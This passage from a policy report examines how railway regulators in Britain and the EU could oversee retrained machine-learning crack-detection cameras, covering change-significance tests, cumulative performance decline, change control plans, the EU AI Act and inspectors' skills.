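A railway company that tests its crack finder properly will find faults in it and eventually have a better version to install. In the EU and Britain, the company makes the first decision about how much scrutiny that version needs. It has to follow *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which governs technical, operational and organisational changes to the railway. The European Commission added the design targets discussed earlier to this regulation in 2015. The EU Agency for Railways' page on the regulation, *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*, mentions no later revision. Britain kept a corrected copy of the regulation after it left the EU.

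The company first considers whether the change affects safety. If it does not, the company records its reasons and goes no further. If it does, and no national rule settles the matter, the company uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is "significant". There are three possible outcomes:

- If the change is not significant, the company manages it under its own procedures and documents why it reached that conclusion.
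- If the change is significant, the company carries out a full risk assessment. It defines the system, identifies the hazards and shows that each is under control. An independent assessment body examines both the process and the results, and the company then declares in writing that the risks are acceptable.
- If the change is significant and other EU law requires the regulator to act, the company also needs the regulator's permission, for example a new authorisation for a vehicle.

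Retraining a crack-detection model will probably rarely require the regulator's permission. The company's own decision about whether a change is significant therefore matters a great deal, and few people check it. According to ORR's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), the assessment body cannot question that decision. The regulator may check how the company reached it, and companies must summarise these decisions in their annual safety reports. An inspector can therefore ask for a list of all model updates with the reason recorded for each.

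A railway company cannot leave the decision to its supplier either. ORR considers a manufacturer's change complete once the product is on the market. A railway company that wants to use the product then proposes a new change, and has to assess whether the product suits its own line.

### Six tests for a retrained model

The regulation lists six criteria for deciding whether a change is significant, without thresholds or an order of priority. ORR suggests starting with accumulation, which it calls additionality, because this determines what the company is judging. The company judges together the safety-related changes made to the same part of the railway since the last full risk assessment, including changes to the work as well as to the software. If the company retrained the model in March and halved its inspection walks in May, it has to judge a June update together with both of those changes.

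The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) treats complexity and novelty, meaning anything new to the railway sector or to the company, as signs that a change may not behave as predicted. A company needs test results to show that an update is small, because even a routine retraining can produce an unexpected model. This includes a twelfth retraining with the same program and the same kind of pictures, which the company could fairly call routine.

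The consequence of failure is the credible worst case, allowing for safety barriers outside the system. For the crack finder, the worst case is a broken rail under a train, and the main outside barrier is the track inspectors' walks. The same update could therefore be significant on a line where the company has cut the walks but not on a line that has kept them.

If these criteria do not settle the matter, ORR considers monitoring and reversibility. Monitoring means the company can see what is happening and react in time. ORR points out that installing equipment is not enough without procedures for responding to its warnings. A company would do badly on monitoring if its only figures came from the camera's own flags, and better if it also checked unflagged track at random.

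A company can reinstall the old version of its software, but the cracks that the new version missed will still be in the track. ORR interprets the reversibility criterion broadly, as the ability to intervene before a hazard causes harm. A company that keeps all its pictures could run the old version on those the new one has examined, then send crews wherever only the old version detects a crack.

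ORR considers it reasonable to call a change not significant if the company is confident that it has identified all significant hazards and can control them. This test gives poor protection when a company is confident because it does not know what its camera misses. Britain's Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS, 2021) advises that a company may need to revise its decision as it learns more about the change. For a learned model, that means deciding provisionally before training and again after testing, when the company knows how the new version behaves.

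In its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), ORR promises updated guidance on applying the regulation to AI, which may give more specific advice. It aims to publish the guidance between October and December 2026.

### Twelve small losses

Suppose a crack-detection model finds 95% of defects when it enters service. The company retrains it every month and installs any new version whose detection rate is within one percentage point of the previous version's. If each update lowers the rate by half a point, every version passes this test, but after a year the model finds only 89% of defects.

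| Version | Detection rate | Loss since previous version | Loss since original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 94.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Update 2 | 94.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Update 3 | 93.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Update 6 | 92.0% | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Update 12 | 89.0% | 0.5 points | 6.0 points |

The company's rule stops none of these updates, yet after a year the system misses 110 of every 1,000 defects instead of 50. If the company compared each version with the original, using the same margin, it would stop the third update.

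Applying the accumulation criterion properly would also reveal the decline, because the company would have to judge the first three updates together, as a loss of 1.5 points, and all twelve as a loss of six. It would still have to decide how large a loss is significant, but it could hardly call the loss insignificant when the system was missing more than twice as many cracks. ORR adds that a company may not split a significant change into smaller ones to avoid a full assessment, although the series of small updates in this example could have happened without that intention.

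But the count restarts after each full risk assessment. If the company assessed the third update in full and accepted it, it would measure later losses from 93.5%. ORR also recommends using the risk management process voluntarily for changes that are not significant, and the company can then omit the independent assessment. The guidance does not make clear whether a voluntary assessment restarts the count. If it does, a company could lower its baseline every few months without an outsider examining the decision. Comparing every update with the original version would prevent this.

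Medical researchers call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines how it could affect medical software. The paper describes one simple rule that compares each update with the original model and another that compares it with the model currently in use. Both require an update to be nearly as good on every measure and better on at least one. The twelve crack finder updates could satisfy the second rule if each also reduced false alarms slightly.

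In their simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred under rules that did not limit the overall rate of mistaken approvals. As with the secret test set, repeated attempts can defeat even a comparison with the original model. Suppose the test wrongly passes an unacceptable update 5% of the time, and the supplier submits twelve such updates, each tested on fresh data. The chance that at least one passes is

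$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

Feng and colleagues propose rules that control mistaken approvals over the whole series of updates. In their simulations, the rules controlled bio-creep without making it much harder for good updates to pass. However, the rules assume that the population and the source of the data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for methods that also work when conditions change, as they do on a railway each season.

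Comparing versions only with the original can also miss a decline. If the crack finder improved to 98% and then fell back to 94%, it would lose four points while staying within one point of the original. The company should therefore also compare each update with the best version so far.

### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, used to approve only frozen models and to review later updates separately. It now also accepts a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer submits the plan with its first application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

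The latest guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed an earlier version from December 2024. The FDA recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes
2. the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
3. an assessment of their impact

FDA approval of a plan does not cover every later change. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the FDA's guidance explains when a change still requires a new application and what the manufacturer must put in the device's labelling.

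The EU AI Act of 2024 treats planned changes similarly. It requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes to it and its performance do not count as substantial modifications as long as the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

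Whether an update counts as a planned change then depends on the provider's written plan. If the plan allowed each version to be up to one point worse than the last, all twelve updates in the example could qualify.

Aviation has been more cautious. The EU Aviation Safety Agency's first guidance on machine learning, a 2021 concept paper that EPSF lists among its references, covers only models that finish learning before approval and stay fixed afterwards. An airline could still install a retrained model, but it would be a new design change that the original approval did not cover.

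Regulation 402/2013 has no special procedure for change plans. But a railway company could define the system in its full risk assessment as a range of versions within fixed limits and ask the assessment body to examine the whole range. It could then reasonably argue that an update within those limits is not significant, though it would still have to record that decision and keep counting accumulated changes.

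### Slow repairs or incomplete tests

Approving every update separately delays improvements. Suppose 1,000 new cracks appear on a network each year, and a new version would find 97% of them instead of 95%. If approval takes four months, about 333 cracks appear in the meantime, and the old version misses about seven more than the new one would have.

A plan avoids this delay, but it protects only against faults that its tests can detect. Suppose 5% of cracks are beside welds. An update raises the detection rate elsewhere from 95% to 96% but lowers it beside welds from 95% to 60%. The overall rate is then

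$$0.95 \times 96\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 94.2\%$$

The updated model's result is within one point of the original's, so the update passes, even though it misses eight times as many cracks beside welds. A separate limit for welds would block the update, but only if whoever wrote the plan had thought to include one. An assessor who examined the update afresh might notice the problem, but might also overlook it.

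A narrow plan is probably the better choice for a crack finder, provided the company keeps checking unflagged track at random. Those checks can reveal a weakness that nobody thought to test for, and a crack usually takes time to become dangerous. A plan is harder to justify for a system that decides whether a train should brake, because a bad update could cause a collision before anyone could remove it.

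### A plan for the crack camera

A plan for the crack camera might look like this:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining the same type of model on new pictures from the approved cameras |
| Changes that need a new assessment | A different camera, a wider scope of use, a new kind of defect or fewer inspection walks |
| Tests | A secret set of verified defects, two weeks of running alongside the old version, and seeded tests with the planners |
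| Limits | Detection no more than one point below the original or the best version so far; separate limits for faint cracks, wet rails and welds; no rise in the joint miss rate |
| Rollback | The old version stays ready for use, a named manager can restore it the same day, and the company runs it on all pictures taken since the update |
| Notice | Planners and track inspectors learn what will change before the update goes into service |
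| Expiry | The plan ends after a year unless the company renews it with fresh evidence |

Reducing the number of inspection walks is on the list of changes that need a new assessment because it affects how much harm a missed crack can do. ORR likewise wants companies to assess a technical change together with its effects on operations. If the company justified an update by planning to cut the walks afterwards, assessing the software alone would leave out the effect of that cut.

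The plan also has to state who bears the burden of proof. With 200 test defects, a loss of half a percentage point is one extra miss, too few to distinguish from chance. If the company installs every update that the test does not show to be worse, a small test set makes it easier for bad versions to pass. Feng and colleagues instead treat an update as unacceptable until the data show otherwise.

This requires many verified defects. Suppose the original and new versions both detect 95% of defects. To have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the new version's detection rate is above 94%, the company needs about 3,300 defects. If it runs both versions on the same defects and they disagree on only 2% of them, it needs about 1,200 to show that the new version is less than one percentage point worse. Testing the separate limit for welds would require a large set of weld defects or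 a wider margin. A company that cannot collect enough defects every month could update its model once or twice a year instead.

### Should certification expire?

EPSF asks whether certification of a system with a learned part needs periodic review, but does not answer the question. It does want companies to manage what it calls the "learning expiry period" by describing how they will make sure the training still matches real conditions.

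The change rules alone cannot ensure this, because they apply only when somebody proposes a change, and drift can make a model less accurate without one. A periodic review would require the company to produce new evidence even if it believed nothing had changed.

The case against periodic review is that good monitoring should find problems sooner, and that a fixed date may encourage people to wait for it. In the twelve-update example, an annual review would reveal the loss only after detection had fallen to 89%. With reviews every five years and losses continuing at the same pace, detection would have fallen to 65% by the time of the review. Reviews can also become a formality in which the company resubmits the original test results.

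A periodic review is still worthwhile as a backstop, because monitoring can fail or measure the wrong thing. For the crack camera, a yearly review seems a reasonable start, with a longer interval if the results stay stable. The company should test the current version and the original on recently verified defects, check whether the test set still resembles the line, and add up every change since approval. If both versions do worse than before, the surroundings or the camera have probably changed. If only the current version does worse, the updates are probably the cause. A serious missed crack should bring the review forward.

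### What to tell the people who use it

EPSF's conditions for training human operators do not cover what they should learn when an update changes a system's limits. For example, the planners who leave flags on wet rails for a dry day do so because so many are false alarms. If an update removed most of these false alarms, the remaining flags on wet rails would be much more likely to be real cracks. Planners who didn't know this would keep postponing them, even though the delay would be more dangerous than before the update.

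Planners need to know when the system's behaviour will change, in which conditions it will flag more or less than before, which known faults remain, and what they should do differently. A version number or a note about "improved performance" would not help them. Here, the notice should tell them to stop postponing flags on wet rails. Track inspectors need a notice too, especially if the new version is weaker somewhere they could check on foot. If the company restores the old version, it has to warn everyone again, because the false alarms will return.

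The company should also check that staff have understood the notice. A few weeks after the update, it could run a seeded test with cracks on wet rails to see whether planners still leave those flags for a dry day. Staff may stop reading notices that arrive every month, which is another reason to update less often and to send a notice only when an update changes something for users.

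## Do regulators need new rules, or new skills?

The railway safety rules described so far do not mention seeded tests, secret test sets or notices about wet rails. An inspector who wants a company to use them has to derive that requirement from general duties, such as the duty to make sure monitoring equipment is fit for purpose. Britain's regulator thinks general duties are enough. Others accept the same duties but doubt that anyone can yet show whether a learning machine meets them.

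### Why ORR wants no special rules for AI

In its action plan of May 2026, ORR commits to applying the existing safety and economic frameworks in proportion to the risk, "rather than introducing new, technology-specific rules". It wants companies to keep their use of AI transparent, governable and auditable, and to continue meeting their existing legal duties, but it does not see regulating AI itself as its job.

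Past failures are one argument for this position. When ORR looked for outside help with a digital safety strategy in November 2025, it gave two examples of the growing risk from software. One was the Cambrian line failure. The other was a power disturbance in August 2019, when several electricity generators tripped at about the same time and the drop in supply frequency triggered safety systems that left 31 trains stranded. Neither involved machine learning, so a law written for AI would not have covered either.

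A general duty also avoids arguments about what counts as AI. If stricter rules applied only to AI, a supplier would have a reason to describe its product as statistics. The American track geometry systems compare a measurement with a written limit, while the crack camera uses a trained model. Under a general duty, a railway company that cuts its inspection walks because of either one has to show that the track is still safe.

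The plan is weaker as evidence that the law is adequate. In January 2026, three government ministers asked ORR how it would enable safe AI innovation "to drive economic growth". ORR wrote the plan in response, using headings that follow the steps suggested in the ministers' letter. The ministers did not ask whether the law had gaps.

ORR considered that question in a separate review for the Department for Transport. It examined whether Britain's main railway safety regulations, known as ROGS, suit a railway that relies more on digital technology, AI and autonomous systems. It found that few people in the industry knew about the existing standards and guidance, and concluded that it should update and publicise its guidance. That is sensible, since a company that overlooks existing guidance could overlook a new law too. But ORR enforces these regulations, so it was reviewing a system it helps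 to run, and the government had not yet published the review by May.

### Six actions and their deadlines

ORR's financial year begins in April, so its deadlines translate as follows:

| Action | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Publish a Digital Safety Strategy and a "strategic risk chapter" on digital systems | September 2026 |
| Use AI to analyse monitoring data, complaints and passenger assistance | September 2026 |
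| Update the guidance on how ROGS and the rules on risk assessment apply to AI | December 2026 |
| Find out what stops data suppliers from publishing data, and whether anonymised or synthetic data could help | December 2026 |
| Report on how AI is used in authorising trains and infrastructure | March 2027 |
| Report on innovative methods of regulation, possibly including sandboxes | March 2027 |

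A sandbox is a time-limited trial in which a company tries something new under the regulator's supervision.

The strategy and the risk chapter may be late. In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026), ORR promised them by the end of September, but its news headlines from 7 September to 9 October do not mention them. Neither do the headlines up to 26 November that accompany *Rail accessibility*, an article by Russell, ORR's head of consumer. This is weak evidence, because the list of headlines leaves out some of ORR's announcements. The headlines also omit the updated legal guidance, but its deadline was still a month away.

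The strategy ORR has described will require companies to include digital risks, including those from AI, in their safety management systems and manage them like any other risk. ORR also wants manufacturers and railway companies to cooperate more closely. The risk chapter is meant to explain how to manage digital safety over a system's whole life, and to stress that companies must understand how a digital system affects their operations. The company with the crack camera would fail that last requirement, because it halved its inspection walks without knowing how many cracks the camera missed.

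Under the ORR tender, the strategy should advocate "robust assurance mechanisms" for AI, whether or not the application is safety-critical, and consider human factors. It should also win more attention from senior managers and look ahead to risks such as quantum computing. ORR offered at most £25,000 and about ten weeks for the work. That could pay for a review of past incidents and a good draft, but hardly for developing a new way to test a machine.

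None of the six actions would by itself show an inspector how to count missed cracks. The work on innovative methods comes closest. ORR plans to follow trials run by GBRX, the strategic technology body for Britain's railway, and one of them concerns infrastructure asset management. ORR also mentions "targeted assurance pilots". It could run one with a willing company to find out how much random checks of unflagged track cost and how many cracks they find.

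### The same duty with a missing number

British safety law requires companies to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Roughly, a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose the company with the crack camera could photograph every line a second time in different light, for £300,000 a year. If the second set of photographs revealed 50 of the 100 cracks that the camera currently misses, each extra crack would cost £6,000 to find, and an inspector could reasonably insist on it. If it revealed only two, each would cost £150,000, and the company might do better to spend the money on more inspection walks. The law is clear enough in both cases. But the company's database doesn't include the cracks that the camera missed, so neither the company nor the inspector can tell which case applies.

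Gaps like this worry those who want more than general duties. EPSF expects some of its requirements for learning systems to need further research, and it lists the number of tests among its open questions. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom argue that current standards do not fully address the problems specific to AI, which makes it "difficult" to assess whether a system complies. They call for dedicated safety specifications. As a manufacturer, Alstom would benefit from knowing exactly what it has to prove.

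Inspectors have always had to judge things without exact numbers, as ORR could point out, but they could usually draw on long experience with similar equipment. An experienced inspector has a fair idea of what a neglected set of points looks like, but few people have seen enough crack finders to recognise a bad one from its paperwork.

### What the standards cover

A standard could supply some of what the general duties leave open, without any change in the law. Several already exist:

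| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716 | Published | Safety and software of railway systems |
| IEC 61508 | Published in 2010 | Safety of electronic systems in general |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Published | Whether a model keeps its performance when conditions change |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 | Guidance on AI in safety-related systems |
| DIN DKE SPEC 99004 | Published in 2025 | Defining the scope of use of AI on railways |
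| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | More detailed treatment of AI in safety-related systems |

TR 5469 divides the making of a learned system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it and generating the output. It suggests ways to reduce the risks, and also recommends safeguards in the surrounding system and monitoring during use. But as a technical report it offers only guidance, so an inspector cannot find that a company has breached it.

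The German specification on scope of use is probably the most immediately useful for the crack camera. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues illustrate the idea with a system from the French research programme Confiance.ai that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Experts specified how bright the picture must be, and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and to be up to 5 millimetres out of place. If a railway company set similar limits for its crack camera, an inspector could check whether the system should have been used on any given picture.

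However, the model can still miss a crack in a picture that meets every such limit. The company therefore also needs a maximum miss rate within the scope of use, and a way to measure it. That maximum depends on the line, so an international standard is unlikely to set it. A standard could more easily specify how to measure the miss rate, for example how to select test defects and how many a company needs for a given level of confidence.

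### How the EU AI Act reaches a train

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that many railway applications fall into the Act's high-risk category, which brings strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. But these requirements apply to railway equipment less directly than this suggests.

As adopted in 2024, the Act has two lists of EU product laws. The first covers products such as toys, lifts and cableways, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component in them. The second covers products such as aircraft, cars and ships' equipment, which have their own approval regimes. It includes the railway interoperability directive, which governs the authorisation of trains and fixed installations.

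Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to AI safety components in railway equipment. The Act amends the interoperability directive so that the Act's requirements "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission adopts new technical specifications concerning such components. These requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight and accuracy. Until the Commission writes them into a railway specification, the AI Act does not require a manufacturer of, say, an obstacle detector to meet them.

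The Act leaves supervision largely unchanged. It amends the directive on equipment but not the one on railway safety, which is the basis for safety management systems and inspectors' visits. If the EU wants inspectors to ask about joint miss rates, it will have to add this to its supervision rules, which the EU Agency for Railways already hopes to revise.

It is also doubtful whether the Act's category would include the crack camera. Although a missed crack can endanger people, the camera is a tool for examining the track and may not count as a component of a train or installation that needs authorisation. In that case the old duty to use suitable monitoring equipment would cover it rather than the new law, which is a point in ORR's favour.

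Some of the Act's provisions cover employers in general, so they do apply directly to railway companies. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. If the company with the crack camera bought software to rate its planners by how quickly they process flags, the Act could regulate that software more strictly than the camera.

Industry has asked for clarity more than for new duties. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report growing pressure from all sides to spell out the requirements. Companies that Cebulski interviewed in 2019 wanted an up-to-date regulator that was open to new technology, because they feared it would refuse innovations it did not understand. Better standards and better-informed staff could meet both requests.

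### A new job for Ireland's rail regulator

The split between the two lists affects Ireland's Commission for Railway Regulation (CRR), which supervises both cableways and railways. According to the CRR's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the regulator is the "market surveillance authority" for cableways under the AI Act, but is only preparing for a possible role in railways. It may therefore gain powers under the Act over AI in cable cars before it gains any over AI in trains.

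Market surveillance authorities check a product and its manufacturer, whereas the railway inspectors described in earlier sections check how a company uses the product. Under the AI Act, these authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation, training data and test data, and in some circumstances its source code. The inspector who asked about the crack camera's training pictures had no such power and got only a count of them.

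Ireland is spreading responsibility for AI across existing regulators, with central bodies such as a National AI Office due by August 2026. In a May copy of its web page, CRR still described the law that would formalise this as forthcoming. This approach gives the job to people who know the equipment, but each of them has to learn about AI. A small regulator might have to recruit a specialist for a handful of cases a year.

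### Can only AI evaluate AI?

Cebulski claims that only AI can monitor and evaluate AI, because the technology is a "black box" too complex for a human brain to assess. He also worries that the company with the most data and the best algorithms could be seen as holding the truth about safety. The regulator, he says, would then need its own algorithms.

A regulator can find out how often a neural network's result is wrong without following a picture through its millions of calculations, which Cebulski rightly says nobody can do. A person can hide pictures of 59 known cracks among ordinary ones and count how many of the cracks the company acts on. Cebulski also expects people with proven technical expertise and a view of the whole railway to keep criticising the machines' analyses.

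Computers can nevertheless check some things that people cannot. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe methods that prove a model will give the same output for every small change to a picture, of which there are far too many to test one by one. Suppose the crack finder gives each picture $x$ a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1 and flags it at 0.5 or above. Engineers can build some networks so that the score never changes by more than a fixed multiple $K$ of the change $\delta$ in the picture:

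$$|s(x+\delta) - s(x)| \le K\,\|\delta\|$$

To alter the output, the score has to reach the other side of 0.5. No change smaller than

$$c = \frac{|s(x) - 0.5|}{K}$$

can do that. For a picture with a score of 0.1 and $K = 2$, the result is $c = 0.2$, on whatever scale the engineers use to measure differences between pictures. They can also search for a change that does alter the output. If they find one of size 0.3, the true limit is between 0.2 and 0.3. A low limit can serve as a warning to send the picture to a person.

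This guarantees that the model's answer is consistent, not that it is correct. The guarantee is reassuring if the picture shows a sound rail, but if it shows a faint crack that the model missed, the same calculation proves that the model will also miss the crack in every picture that differs by less than 0.2. These methods apply mathematics to a model, so an auditor may need a computer to use them, but they don't show that she needs another AI.

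A regulator could still train a second crack finder and run it on the company's pictures. Crews would visit the places where only one model flagged a crack. The regulator could even estimate how many cracks both had missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish. If the company's model finds $A$ cracks, the regulator's finds $B$, and both find $m$ of the same ones, the estimated total is

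$$\hat N = \frac{A \times B}{m}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 cracks, and each model finds 900. If their misses are unrelated, both models find the same 810 cracks, and the estimate is exactly 1,000. But if the regulator trained its model on pictures similar to the other model's, both might miss the same 80 faint cracks. They would then have 880 finds in common, and the estimate would be about 920. Since the models found 920 cracks between them, the regulator would conclude that almost none were left, although 80 remained.

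The formula works only if the two models' misses are unrelated, and the regulator can't find that out from the models. It needs a test set of rails whose true condition people have established in some other way. It could also use this set to test the company's model directly. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore build a test set before it builds its own model.

### The regulator's own machines

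ORR already uses AI to help its staff find information. It has tested a tool called Workshopping AI Support Individual (WAISI), which searches large collections of data for evidence that ORR's asset management team might have overlooked. ORR trained the tool on selected internal documents and designed it to show its working so that staff can check its sources. ORR also plans to use AI to find emerging risks in companies' reports. Such tools could help an inspector notice that three companies have reported the same camera fault, but they do not test whether a camera finds cracks.

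Their use in authorisation needs more care. ORR is considering using AI to help assess applications, and it will look at how applicants use AI to produce evidence and how assessment bodies use it to evaluate that evidence. In an extreme case, one program might write a safety argument, another check it and a third summarise it for the regulator. All three could miss that nobody had examined the rails labelled "sound", because this isn't recorded in the documents. The regulator can guard against this by having a person trace some claims back to a physical check, as the inspector did with a single picture.

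### Who has the skills?

ORR employs over 370 people, but they also handle the economic regulation of the railway and monitor England's major roads. ORR has one dedicated specialist inspector for digital safety and has been training other inspectors to use its set of questions. In the tender for the digital safety strategy, ORR describes this training as "initial" and does not say how many inspectors it has trained. If a digital inspection takes two weeks, including preparation and the report, a single specialist who did nothing else could complete about 20 a year.

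ORR recognises that it needs to do more, and its *A safer railway* includes plans to develop in-house expertise and inspect digital safety. In 2026, an independent review of ORR by Richard Judge, a former head of Britain's general safety regulator, made 12 recommendations, some about how ORR uses its skills and expertise. The government had yet to decide whether to accept them.

EPSF admitted in 2023 that it lacked expertise in machine learning. A good interviewer can still discover a great deal about the crack camera without knowing how to train a model, so this gap does not show that EPSF's inspectors are unprepared. But the tests in this report depend on choosing samples properly and knowing how much a small number of cases can prove. A regulator that can hire only one new specialist might therefore benefit more from a statistician than from a software engineer.

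Independent assessors can provide some of the missing knowledge. They already examine significant changes, and a specialist firm can spread the cost of an expert over many clients. But the railway company usually appoints the assessor. The assessor also examines the system at the time of a change, and may not see how planners use it a year later. On the Cambrian line, the assessor spotted the missing safety case but still accepted a poor substitute. A regulator therefore needs enough knowledge to question the assessor's work. ORR relies on authorisation, and on enforcement where necessary, to ensure that signalling software is sound, so weak assessments are a direct problem for the regulator.

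Regulators could also share experts. Cebulski proposed a common platform because he feared that large companies would benefit from digital tools while small ones could not afford them. The same reasoning applies to regulators. If ten countries use the same crack finder, one team could question the supplier, check the version history and design the tests for all of them. Each country would still have to contribute verified defects from its own track, because its cameras may differ. Its inspectors would also have to find out what their planners do with the flags.

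### Where a new rule would help

ORR and EPSF would probably judge the company with the crack camera the same way, because existing law already forbids it to cut its inspection walks without assessing the risk. They might disagree about what should happen next. ORR could ask the company to manage the risk and judge the result under general duties, while EPSF would want to know how anyone can demonstrate the accuracy of the next version. Better methods and people who can apply them would do more to settle this than another general duty to be safe.

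Two new rules could still make supervision easier. The first would give railway regulators access to a supplier's test results, error rates and version history, similar to the access the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities. A railway company can demand this information in a contract, but a small company may have little influence over a large supplier, and many contracts are already signed. The second rule would require companies to keep the pictures, model versions and human decisions needed for a replay, because nobody can create those records after a rail has broken.

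A maximum miss rate for crack-detecting cameras is better left out of the law, because the safe rate depends on how often people also inspect the track. A camera that misses 5% of cracks may be acceptable on a line that inspectors walk twice a week but dangerous on one they no longer walk.
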